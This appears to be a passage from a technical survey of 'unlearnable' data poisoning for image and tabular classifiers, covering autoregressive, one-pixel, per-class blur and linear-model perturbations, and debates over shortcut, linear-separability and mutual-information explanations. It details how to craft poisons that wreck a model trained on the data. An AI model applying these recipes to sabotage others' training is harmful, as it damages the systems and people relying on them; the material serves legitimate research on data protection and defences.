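The perturbation budget in the ImageNet row was 16/255, twice the usual one. For that row's sample-wise column, Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the images in the subset to save time, which lowered the clean accuracy.

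With 100 classes, random guessing is right 1% of the time. Networks trained on class-wise noise scored within a few points of this, but those trained on sample-wise noise still scored above 10%, so they had learned something about the images. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that error-minimizing noise often protects data more strongly when it is class-wise.

### Writing the shortcut by hand

If a network fails because it learns a link between noise and label, the poisoner can write that link into the data without using a model to craft the noise. Any rule for adding noise works if it depends on the label and a network learns it more readily than the image content. The simplest rules add a random pattern of coloured blocks, or synthetic noise that a linear classifier can separate by class.

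#### Patterns that follow a formula

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, used noise in which each value is a weighted sum of its neighbours. In a window of three by three pixels, the first eight values determine the ninth:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

Each class has its own coefficients $\beta$ for each of the three colour channels. To perturb an image, the poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides the window from left to right and top to bottom, computing one new value at each position. The poisoner then cuts off the random border and scales the rest to a fixed magnitude before adding it to the image.

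The random border makes the noise different for every image, so the images of a class share only a rule. With ordinary class-wise noise they share a pattern, which a trainer can recover by averaging them.

Convolutional networks are well suited to finding such a rule, since their first layers slide small filters across the image in the same way. A filter with weights $\beta_8,\dots,\beta_1$ and $-1$ computes the weighted sum minus the actual value, and the result is zero at every position on noise with those coefficients. Noise from another class gives other results. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this to set the weights of a three-layer network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly.

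A program chooses the coefficients to make the classes easy to tell apart. It draws a random set, scales it to sum to one, and applies the matching filter to the noise of each class it has already processed. If any response is too close to zero, it discards the set and draws again. Because the coefficients sum to one, the filter's weights sum to zero, so flat areas of the photograph also produce no response and don't interfere with the signal.

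The hand-built network proves only that the noise is easy to classify on its own. Experiments are needed to show whether a network will learn the noise rather than the photograph underneath. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 11.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from 93.62%, and 4.24% on CIFAR-100, down from 75.30%. The same processes also worked on SVHN and STL-10, two other ten-class datasets with images from different sources and, in one case, of a different size. More surprisingly, accuracy fell to 19.66% for a vision transformer, which isn't built around sliding filters, so the argument about filters can't be the whole explanation.

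The perturbations were fairly small, equivalent in overall size to changing each colour value by about 4.6/255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe them as quick to generate without a graphics card, but *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that generating them for CIFAR-10 took more than four hours, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimizing noise. The long time may be due more to the program than to the formula, which has to fill in the values one after another.

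#### One pixel per class

Wu and colleagues changed only one pixel in each image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. The pixel can change by any amount, so the method doesn't keep to the usual limit on perturbation size and relies instead on people not noticing one odd dot.

The choice of pixel matters, because the signal has to stand out from what the photographs already contain. For each class $k$, position $p$ and colour $\xi$, Wu and colleagues measured how much the change would alter each image, and scored the candidate by

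$$G_k(p,\xi)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}[d(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x\in D_k}[d(x)]},\qquad d(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}|x_j(p)-\xi_j|,$$

where $x_j(p)$ is the value of colour channel $j$ at that position and $D_k$ is the set of images in the class. The best pixel differs a lot from the original images, and by about the same amount in all of them. They tried only the eight colours in which every channel is fully on or off, which leaves 8,192 candidates per class on CIFAR-10. The search took about 30 seconds.

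A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 15.56% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet it reached 9.68%, compared with 76.18% after training on clean data. The shortcut still worked when the images were randomly cropped and flipped during training, which moves the pixel. Larger networks didn't avoid it either. Wu and colleagues trained versions of one architecture with between 0.37 million and 146 million parameters, and all of them ended with between 14% and 22% accuracy.

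A network trained on clean images classified 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly, so changing one pixel didn't remove the information about the objects, and parameters that use it exist. Wu and colleagues suggest that gradient descent doesn't reach those parameters because it tends to stop at a solution close to where it started. They found that when training accuracy first reached 90%, the parameters had moved much less on one-pixel data than on clean data. Using the pixel is enough to bring the training loss down, and after that the gradients do little to build detectors for ears or wheels. "Nothing to learn" is therefore more defensible if it means that little remains to be learned from the picture once the network has found the pixel.

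#### A different blur for each class

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the images instead of adding anything to them. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using a small grid of weights called a filter. The poisoner uses a secret seed to generate a random three-by-three filter for each class, with one weight set to 1 and the others drawn between 0 and 0.3. The poisoner then applies the filter to every image in the class and rescales the pixel values to the normal range. Processing CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds.

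The resulting ResNet-18 accuracies were 18.48% on CIFAR-10, 12.69% on CIFAR-100 and 8.96% on a 100-class ImageNet subset. The damage comes from blurring each class differently. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred all of CIFAR-10 with one filter of the same kind, a network trained on those images still reached 90.47%.

They also tested whether the network relied on the filters to classify images. Accuracy was 99.91% when they blurred each test image with the filter of its own class, and 2.53% when they blurred the same images with the filter of the next class.

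Their theoretical example helps explain how a blur can carry a label. Suppose the clean data consist of two round clouds of points, one per class, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The best classifier is a flat boundary halfway between them. Blurring stretches each cloud because it makes neighbouring values vary together, and different filters stretch the clouds differently. The best boundary for the blurred data is therefore curved and depends on the shapes of the clouds as well as their positions. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that whatever filter the first class has, the poisoner can choose one for the second that makes this boundary less accurate on the clean clouds than the flat one. In photographs, the corresponding signal is how sharply the brightness changes from one pixel to the next, which is present at every edge.

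The blur has to change the images a lot to work, though. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that it changes the colour values in CIFAR-10 by 21.87/255 on average, and that a ResNet-18 reached 87.45% accuracy when the changes were clipped to the usual 8/255. The poisoner also has to delete the originals, since a trainer with some matching pairs of clean and blurred images could undo the blur. Even without such pairs, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, substantially improved accuracy by sharpening the images and filtering their frequencies.

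### A crafting model with one layer

The designed shortcuts show that a deep crafting model isn't necessary, but they use no information about the images except, at most, their colours. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, published in January 2026, does use a crafting model, but only a linear classifier with no hidden layers. For each class, the classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results.

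The poisoner first trains this classifier $f$ on the clean images for 30 iterations and freezes it. Then 30 PGD-like steps adjust the noise on each image to minimise

$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),u\big),$$

and the poisoner releases $x-\delta$, the image with the noise subtracted. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, applied to the noise alone, so it rewards noise that the classifier would label "dog" if the picture is of a dog. The second term measures how far the prediction on the released image is from $u$, a distribution that gives every class the same probability. It removes whatever the linear classifier could have used to recognise the dog. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.9, and values from 0.3 upwards generally worked well too.

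For a linear classifier, subtracting the noise from a photograph subtracts the noise's scores from the photograph's scores. If the noise scores highly for "dog", the released image therefore scores lower for "dog" than the photograph does. The crafting model's loss falls on the noise and rises on the image, so the method doesn't belong to either of the two recipes alone. The trainer's network learns the reverse relation, that a systematic shortage of this pattern means "dog", but clean photographs of dogs don't have the shortage.

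Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 40.53 seconds, about a fortieth of the time for error-minimizing noise on the same equipment. Targeted loss-raising noise took about 11 hours. A ResNet-18 trained on images perturbed with a budget of 8/255 reached an accuracy of 12.77% on CIFAR-10, 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on a 100-class ImageNet subset. Four other architectures reached between 14.05% and 20.32% on CIFAR-10.

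The researchers also added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images, and the network predicted the label of the noise 96.36% of the time. In a similar test, Wu and colleagues had found about 49% for error-minimizing noise on training images, so the effect of the noise here depends much less on the image underneath.

The method is named after the claim that unlearnable data in general works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. The researchers tested this with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack on trained models that does the most damage when the function is close to linear. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with half of the images perturbed and another on clean data only. An attack of size 1/255 lowered the first network's accuracy by 44.4 points and the second's by 28.0. They found this larger drop with all eight kinds of unlearnable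 data they tried, including loss-raising, error-minimizing and autoregressive noise.

This is suggestive, but the measure is indirect. A network that relies on faint patterns is easy to fool with them whether or not it has become more linear, so the shortcut explanation predicts the same result. The success of a linear crafting model is better evidence for the narrower claim that a pattern simple enough for a linear classifier to learn can mislead a deep network.

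### From images to tables

An image perturbation can spread over thousands of similar values. A row in a table of customers or patients has perhaps a few dozen entries, and some are categories, such as job title, that may not allow a small change. He, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended unlearnable data to such tables in *UTOPIA*. They also noted that models of tabular data usually rely on a few influential columns and ignore noise elsewhere.

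Their method uses redundancy between columns. It first trains a crafting model on the clean table and finds pairs of numerical columns with a correlation above 0.5. In each pair, it perturbs the column with more influence on the loss to raise the loss, which hides the real signal, and perturbs the other column to lower the loss, which creates a shortcut. A projection step keeps numbers within their valid ranges and replaces categories only with other valid ones.

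He and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with four neural networks. On a dataset of dry bean measurements, one transformer's score fell from 92.36% to 13.65%. The effect was weakest on a customer-churn dataset, where a simple network still reached 61.02%, compared with 91.60% on clean data.

Both the loss-raising part of the method and the shortcut contribute to the effect. On a dataset of spoken Japanese vowels, the TabNet network reached 15.24% accuracy with the full method, 30.30% without the loss-raising part and 32.67% without the shortcut. The perturbed tables also affected XGBoost, a widely used method that builds decision trees and has no layers. On a dataset of obesity levels, XGBoost trained on the perturbed data reached between 27% and 35%, depending on the model used to craft the perturbations, while the four neural networks trained on clean data reached between 86% and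 96%.

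## Do both strategies work by creating shortcuts?

Designed patterns are built to be shortcuts. Wu and colleagues moved error-minimizing noise onto other images and found that networks use it in much the same way. It is harder to say whether loss-raising noise works as a shortcut because, according to Fowl and colleagues, the faint features it adds also occur in clean photographs of other classes.

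In 2022, Yu and colleagues argued that both kinds of noise work as shortcuts because of one property that all effective perturbations share.

### Fitting a linear classifier to the noise

The property is linear separability, which means that a linear classifier can assign every item in a set to its class. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the noise from each perturbed CIFAR-10 image, paired with the image's label. They reported the training accuracy, so the test shows whether a separating rule exists but gives little evidence of whether the rule would work on new noise.

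The classifier reached 100% accuracy on DeepConfuse, the kernel method, error-minimizing noise and class-targeted adversarial poisoning, and 91.5% on untargeted adversarial poisoning, but only 49.9% on clean photographs. A two-layer network reached at least 99.9% on each kind of noise and 70.1% on clean photographs.

The agreement is surprising because none of these methods aims for separable noise, and some have opposite objectives. It may have arisen because the crafting models all used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and makes the network piecewise linear. Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth curve, and made new error-minimizing and loss-raising noise. The linear classifier still reached 92.7% on the untargeted poison and 100% on the other two.

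Separability could still be a side effect of whatever makes the poisons work. To test this, the researchers generated separable noise unconnected to any crafting model. For CIFAR-10, their program uses only the photographs' labels. It picks a different corner of a 25-dimensional cube for each class and draws random points around it. Each point becomes a five-by-five grid of numbers. The program enlarges each number into a block of eight by eight pixels, crops the result to the size of the image, and scales it to an overall size equivalent to changing every colour value by 6/255.

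A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on a 100-class ImageNet subset. Generating the noise took less than three seconds on one processor core. On the same machine, error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisoning for CIFAR-10 each took about an hour with a graphics card.

Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient for a poison to work, but this conclusion, taken literally, is contradicted by their own control experiment. When they gave every pixel its own number instead of enlarging the noise into blocks, the noise was still separable by construction, but the trained networks remained highly accurate on clean images. They suggest that the blocks help because neighbouring pixels are similar in natural images too. The trainer's usual augmentations probably matter as well. A random crop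 shifts the image by a few pixels, which scrambles a pattern that differs from pixel to pixel but leaves most of an eight-pixel block in place. To work, the noise must therefore still predict the label after the trainer crops and flips the images.

### A poison that isn't linearly separable

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with newer poisons and found an exception. Autoregressive noise is an effective poison, but a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of it, compared with 53.88% of the clean photographs.

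The figure is low because a linear classifier gives each pixel position a fixed weight for each class, so it needs positions where the noise tends to take a particular value for that class. Autoregressive noise has no such positions, because the noise on images of the same class follows a shared rule but has no fixed pattern.

Linear separability is therefore not necessary either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed that effective perturbations are "simple" in a broader sense. This is probably right but much vaguer, since a pattern that is simple for one kind of network can be undetectable to another. They also suspected that optimised methods produce separable noise because optimisers find it easily. Autoregressive noise comes from a formula, so no optimiser pushed it towards separability. Class-wise noise is trivially separable, because any ten different patterns are separable.

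### Noise alone or whole images

Papers also seem to disagree about the linear separability of adversarial poisoning. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) group it with autoregressive noise as poorly separable, although Yu and colleagues had measured 91.5% and 100%.

Most of the conflict arises because the studies fitted the classifier to different things. Yu and colleagues fitted it to the noise alone, while Zhu and colleagues fitted it both to the noise and to the whole perturbed images (photograph plus noise). For adversarial poisoning, Zhu and colleagues' results were 86.53% for the noise and 56.96% for the perturbed images, compared with 47.99% for clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had already found the same pattern, as the table of their measurements shows.

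| Perturbation of CIFAR-10 | Linear fit to the noise alone | Linear fit to the perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.94% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 100% | 100% |
| One pixel per class | 99.93% | 100% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poisoning | 100% | 62.40% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% |

The remaining difference between 86.53% and 100% may come from the fitting procedure, because the linear classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained also fitted clean images less well. The kernel method's results are harder to explain, because a linear classifier fitted 31.48% of its perturbed images in one paper and 95.02% in the other, and neither paper accounts for a gap that large.

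The right-hand column is closer to the problem the trainer's network has to solve, because the network receives only whole images. Error-minimizing noise makes the entire training set easy enough for a linear classifier. Adversarial poisoning barely changes how easy the set is to classify, and its noise is easy to classify only when separated from the photographs.

This difference affects which networks a poison damages. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network with two fully connected layers, which reached 56.15% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. Error-minimizing noise lowered its accuracy to 32.50%, but adversarial poisoning and autoregressive noise barely changed it (55.78% and 56.75%). The latter two poisons left a ResNet-18 with 11.21% and 17.41%. If separable noise were enough by itself, adversarial poisoning should have hurt the small network too.

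For class-wise noise, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, proved that the whole images can become separable. Suppose each class has its own random pattern that moves every colour value up or down by $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $N$ images, $C$ classes and $d$ colour values per image, the perturbed images are linearly separable with probability at least

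$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The guarantee applies only to very large images. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, $d\epsilon^2/18$ is about 0.17, and the formula gives a value far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The experiment is more convincing. A linear classifier that used the ten noise patterns as its weights correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed training images, while the best linear fit they found for clean CIFAR-10 had 46.53% accuracy. They also observed that random crops and flips easily break the linear separability of poisoned images, though a two-layer network can still fit them.

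### Mutual information between clean and perturbed features

Zhu and colleagues proposed a different common property. They look at a network's features, the list of numbers that its last layer turns into a prediction. Let $Z$ be the features of a clean image and $Z'$ those of its perturbed version. The mutual information between them is

$$I(Z,Z')=\int\!\!\int p(z,z')\,\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\,dz\,dz'.$$

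Here $p(z,z')$ is the joint probability density of the two sets of features, and $p(z)$ and $p(z')$ are their separate densities. If the features are independent, the fraction equals 1 everywhere and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information grows as the clean features determine the perturbed ones more precisely. The hypothesis is that a good poison makes the network's features for the two versions of an image nearly independent, so the mutual information falls.

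Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimated the mutual information of the resulting single numbers with a histogram, and averaged the estimates. They did this within each class, then averaged over the classes. For a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.7122 with clean images, 0.6747 with random noise, 0.6400 with error-minimizing noise and 0.5871 with adversarial poisoning. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

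They then ranked random noise, eight earlier poisons and their own new one by how much each lowered accuracy and by how much mutual information each removed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation with the drop in accuracy was only 0.03 for the separability of the noise and 0.28 for the separability of the images.

Those figures exaggerate the advantage somewhat. The separability rankings leave out random noise, which is an easy case because it removes little information and barely lowers accuracy. Without it, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70. Without the paper's own poison, which was designed to reduce mutual information, the correlation falls to 0.57, and with only eight poisons left, a correlation of that size could fairly easily be chance. Separability was above 90% for the noise of most of these poisons, so it had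 little room to vary with their strength. It may still distinguish poisons that work from noise that doesn't.

Changing the mutual information directly gives better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues added a term to the error-minimizing objective that reduces mutual information, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. Adding the same term to adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%. Yet the improved error-minimizing noise removed more mutual information than plain adversarial poisoning (0.1786 against 0.1251) and lowered accuracy less.

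Under adversarial training, error-minimizing noise lowered the mutual information by 0.0731, about the same as in ordinary training (0.0722), but it lowered accuracy by only 0.53 points instead of 70.28. Random noise also removes more information under adversarial training, which partly explains this mismatch. Even after subtracting the effect of random noise, the drop in information was only about 40% smaller than in ordinary training, while the loss of accuracy nearly vanished.

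Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the network's error on clean images, assuming that the features of each class follow bell-shaped distributions. The bound rises as mutual information falls. A higher bound allows more errors but doesn't guarantee them, so the proof doesn't establish that lowering mutual information makes the network less accurate.

Their own poison, MI-UE, is based on a second bound, which suggests that packing each class's features closely together lowers the mutual information. The poisoner alternately trains a crafting model and adjusts the noise so that perturbed images with the same label get similar features and those with different labels get different ones. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 9.95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. A linear classifier could fit 99.91% of the perturbed images, so the training set was almost perfectly linearly separable,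 even though the method was designed to reduce mutual information.

If a network relies on the noise instead of the image, removing the noise should change its features a great deal, so the mutual information between its features with and without the noise should be low. Low mutual information is therefore probably an effect of most shortcuts, which makes the shortcut and mutual-information accounts look more compatible.

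### Does the network stop learning?

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, give another reason for rejecting linear separability as a full explanation. They think one should study how the parameters change during training, not only the finished network's accuracy. For each layer, they hold the other layers fixed, look for the small parameter change that moves the training loss most, and record how far the loss moves. If it hardly moves, further updates to that layer accomplish little, and they call its parameters unlearnable.

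Ye and colleagues count the learnable parameters throughout training on poisoned data and divide by the count for clean data. They call this ratio the "unlearnable distance", and a small value means that learning largely stopped. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.157 for the one-pixel method, 0.187 for error-minimizing noise and 0.343 for synthetic separable noise. For adversarial poisoning it was 1.639, so that network had more learnable parameters than one trained on clean images. They conclude that adversarial poisoning is an effective attack but doesn't produce truly unlearnable data, because the network keeps learning the wrong features.

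The conclusion about wrong features agrees with the experiments by Fowl and colleagues, but the ratio doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of poison. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, it was 1.430 for the one-pixel method and 1.796 for synthetic separable noise. Both are plain shortcuts that left the network with less than 5% accuracy. The order reversed with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where the ratio was 1.573 for error-minimizing noise and 0.584 for adversarial poisoning.

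### A linear example

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how the two recipes are alike and how they differ. The example is hypothetical, and its numbers are calculated, not experimental results.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each item has 10,401 independent features, which vary around their class average with a variance of 1:

- One strong feature has an average of $y$.
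- 400 weak features have an average of $0.1y$ each.
- 10,000 empty features have an average of 0 in both classes.

The poisoner may shift any feature of any training item by up to 0.2. That is a small change to the strong feature, but it is enough to reverse a weak one. The trainer uses a linear classifier whose weights $w$ are proportional to the class averages in the training data, which is the best possible classifier for data of this kind. If $\mu$ contains the averages for class $+1$ in the test data, its accuracy is

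$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

On clean data, $w=\mu$. The numerator is $1+400\times0.1^2=5$, the length of $w$ is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the accuracy is $\Phi(2.24)$, or 98.7%.

**Shifting the weak features against the label** changes their averages from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. The new classifier gives these features negative weights, which fit the poisoned data exactly as well as the positive weights fitted the clean data. On clean data, the numerator becomes $1-400\times0.1\times0.1=-3$, and the accuracy is $\Phi(-1.34)$, or 9.0%.

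**Shifting the weak features with the label** raises their averages to $0.3y$. The new classifier gives these features too much weight, but with the correct sign. The numerator on clean data is $1+400\times0.3\times0.1=13$ and the length of $w$ is $\sqrt{37}\approx6.08$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(2.14)$, or 98.4%.

**Shifting the empty features with the label** changes their averages from 0 to $0.2y$. In clean data these features contain only random variation, so they add nothing to the numerator, which stays at 5. But they make $w$ much longer, at $\sqrt{405}\approx20.1$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(0.25)$, or about 60%.

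| Change to the training data | Original classifier on the poisoned data | New classifier on the poisoned data | New classifier on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Weak features, against the label | 9.0% | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Weak features, with the label | about 100% | about 100% | 98.4% |
| Empty features, with the label | 98.7% | about 100% | about 60% |

The original classifier corresponds to a crafting model trained on clean data. Shifting the weak features against the label raises this classifier's loss, as in the loss-raising strategy. The original classifier then does exactly as badly on the poisoned data as the new one does on clean data. Shifting the empty features creates a pure shortcut, like a designed pattern.

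In all three cases, the noise alone is perfectly separable because it is a constant shift that depends only on the label, but the damage ranges from almost nothing to nearly total. The separability of the whole data distinguishes the cases better. Reversing the weak features leaves the data exactly as separable as before. Similarly, adversarial poisoning raised the linear fit to whole images only from 53.94% to 62.40%. The empty features make the data almost perfectly separable, as error-minimizing noise does.

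Mutual information does no better here. A linear classifier's features are the data themselves, and the shifts are constant within each class. Adding a constant doesn't change how precisely one version of the data determines the other, so estimating mutual information separately for each class, as Zhu and colleagues do, would give the same result for all three poisons.

The example also reproduces a difference in how much the two strategies reduce accuracy. With pure shortcuts, random variation overwhelms the useful signal, which can push accuracy down towards 50%, or chance for two classes, but never below it. Only the reversed features can make the classifier systematically wrong. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Fowl and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, in which adversarial poisoning took a ResNet-18 below chance and error-minimizing noise did not.

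The original classifier gives the empty features no weight, so its gradient contains no information about them. A poisoner who perturbs data to lower the loss of a fully trained crafting model would strengthen the weak features, which does almost no harm. That may be why error-minimizing noise needs a barely trained crafting model.

### The Gaussian model of Tao and colleagues

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) analysed a similar model, with one strong feature of average $y$ and $d$ weak features of average $\eta y$. The poisoner's budget is $2\eta$, just enough to reverse a weak feature. They proved that shifting with or against the label raises the error on clean data, and that shifting against it always does more harm.

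The size of the effect depends on the number of weak features, $d$. When the poisoner reverses these features, the classifier gets worse as $d$ grows. When the poisoner strengthens them, accuracy first falls and then recovers as $d$ grows, since many weak features that point the right way make a good classifier even with exaggerated weights. With a variance of 1, strengthening lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 percentage points, according to the accuracy formula. Their model has no empty features, so it covers the first two shifts in the example above but not the pure shortcut.

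Tao and colleagues also tried both directions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using an ordinary network trained on clean images to compute the noise. A ResNet-18 reached 15.70% accuracy when the noise pushed each image towards a wrong class, and 61.35% when it pushed each image further towards its own class. This order matches the theorem, but the second kind of noise lowered accuracy by 33 points, far more than the theoretical model allows. Real networks evidently don't weight their features as well as the ideal classifier does.

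The 61.35% is also much higher than the 19.93% that Huang and colleagues got by lowering the loss of a barely trained crafting model. The set-ups differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the evidence from the empty features.

Sharing the noise within a class removed most of the difference. When Tao and colleagues computed one helpful perturbation per class, accuracy fell from 61.35% to 13.58%. One random pattern per class, which is a pure shortcut, gave 10.12%. In a related experiment with a different noise limit, random patterns failed against one architecture, DenseNet-121. Tao and colleagues suggest that networks differ in how strongly they are biased toward such simple patterns.

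### What the network still knows

An important limit of the linear example is that its features exist before training starts. A deep network has to learn its own features, and a shortcut may prevent it from learning useful ones. We can't tell from clean test accuracy whether this has happened.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the shortcut explanation by retraining only the last layer. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and saved it after each of 60 epochs. They then froze all but the last layer of each saved network and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the original training set. If the frozen layers compute nothing useful, a new last layer can't help much. Doing the same with an untrained network gave a baseline accuracy of 35.97%.

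The table shows the clean test accuracy after ordinary training and the highest accuracy that any saved network reached with a new last layer.

| Training data | After ordinary training | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | – | 35.97% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 58.73% |
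| Kernel method | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| One pixel per class | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% |

Adversarial poisoning gives the lowest accuracy after ordinary training but the highest with a new last layer. The network has learned features that distinguish the classes, and the new layer mostly has to connect them to the right labels. This agrees with the relabelling test by Fowl and colleagues, in which the same kind of images trained a good classifier once they had different labels. The features also kept improving throughout training, so the final network did about as well as the best one from any point in training.

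By contrast, a network trained with sample-wise error-minimizing noise was only 3.59 points better than an untrained one, and with class-wise noise it was slightly worse. So the noise does seem to keep a ResNet-18 from learning much about the pictures, even though Huang and colleagues' "nothing to learn" explanation describes the mechanism badly.

The table reports the best epoch, which can be misleading for the designed patterns. With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, the network learned useful features in the first few epochs and lost them as training continued, so a trainer would have to save the early networks to benefit.

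The contrast held for other datasets. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, training a new last layer gave 87.06% accuracy after adversarial poisoning, 26.76% after sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 32.05% with an untrained network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 44.37%, 16.12% and 8.13%. The architecture mattered more than the dataset. After error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer reached 49.57%, about 12 points above its untrained baseline, while GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, was 7 points below its untrained baseline.

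### What this means for protecting data

People who perturb their photographs usually want to keep a model from learning anything from them, and low test accuracy is weak evidence that they have succeeded. Adversarial poisoning produces the lowest test accuracy in the table, yet it leaves the most usable information in the network. Error-minimizing noise gives better protection against a company that reuses a trained network as a general image encoder, at least if the network is convolutional. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend last-layer retraining as a routine check for new methods, which seems sensible because the table's two columns differ so much.

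The 69.99% is better read as a measurement of what leaked into the network than as a practical attack. Training a new last layer on the poisoned network takes 5,000 clean, labelled images of the same classes, and a trainer who has those could get a better classifier by training on them alone. When Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, which is the same number of images, it reached 82.6%. A new last layer might be more useful to a trainer who has only a few clean images, but the experiment didn't cover that case.

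Class-wise noise blocked feature learning well in its error-minimizing form, but it has another weakness. A trainer can use a linear classifier to find the shared patterns, then project them out of the images before training.

Perturbations aimed at one task may also leave the images useful for another. Ye and colleagues trained a single network on photographs of indoor scenes from the Taskonomy dataset to classify the scene, find key points, estimate depth and divide the image into regions. Error-minimizing noise had no significant effect in this setting. A shortcut that predicts "kitchen" gives the network little help in estimating how far away the table is, so training still pushes the network to learn from the picture.

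## Which kind is stronger against ordinary training?

Most papers on unlearnable data compare methods by training a network without countermeasures and measuring its accuracy on clean test images. On this measure, two papers from 2021 ranked loss-raising and error-minimizing noise in opposite orders.

### The disagreement in 2021

Huang and colleagues perturbed every training image in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the result for 60 epochs. When each image had its own loss-raising perturbation, made with 20 PGD steps, the network still learned to classify clean images, as it did with random noise. When each image had its own error-minimizing perturbation, accuracy on clean images stayed below 23% throughout training. They concluded that only error-minimizing noise was effective when each image had its own perturbation. Their loss-raising noise did some damage when all the images of a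 class shared one pattern, but accuracy still reached about 50% before it fell.

Later that year, Fowl and colleagues reported that a ResNet-18 reached 6.25% accuracy after training on adversarial poisons and 19.85% on error-minimizing noise. It reached 31.10% on data from DeepConfuse, 53.67% on data from a method that steers the training gradients in a harmful direction, and 84.24% on data from TensorClog. Huang and colleagues had measured almost the same accuracy for error-minimizing noise, 19.93%, so the two papers' results differed only for loss-raising noise.

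Fowl and colleagues used 250 PGD steps instead of 20 and applied random augmentations while computing the poisons. The augmentations made little difference, as accuracy with a variant of their optimiser was 6.17% with them and 6.96% without. The number of steps mattered much more, and using fewer weakened the poisons.

The number of PGD steps may not explain everything. In their 2022 paper on learning speed, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used only ten steps, and the network still ended at 61.84% accuracy, well below its accuracy on clean data. Their attack used the class-targeted objective, whereas the standard attack that Huang and colleagues cite is untargeted. Untargeted poisons vary a lot in strength, so Huang and colleagues may also have happened to produce weak ones.

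### Peak accuracy reverses the ranking

The 6.25% is the network's accuracy at the end of training, but a trainer can instead use early stopping, which means testing the network on held-back images during training and keeping the version that did best. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 and recorded both the peak and the final accuracy. The table shows six of the 25 versions.

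| Perturbation of CIFAR-10 | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-raising, 10 PGD steps | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| Loss-raising, 100 PGD steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| Loss-raising, 250 PGD steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Random noise in four patches, class-wise | 24.51% | 11.45% |

The 250-step poison has the lowest final accuracy, but someone who stops training at epoch 8 gets a network with more than 50% accuracy. Both kinds of error-minimizing noise have much lower peak accuracies. Random noise in four patches, which needs no crafting model, has the lowest peak of all 25, and its final accuracy is also low.

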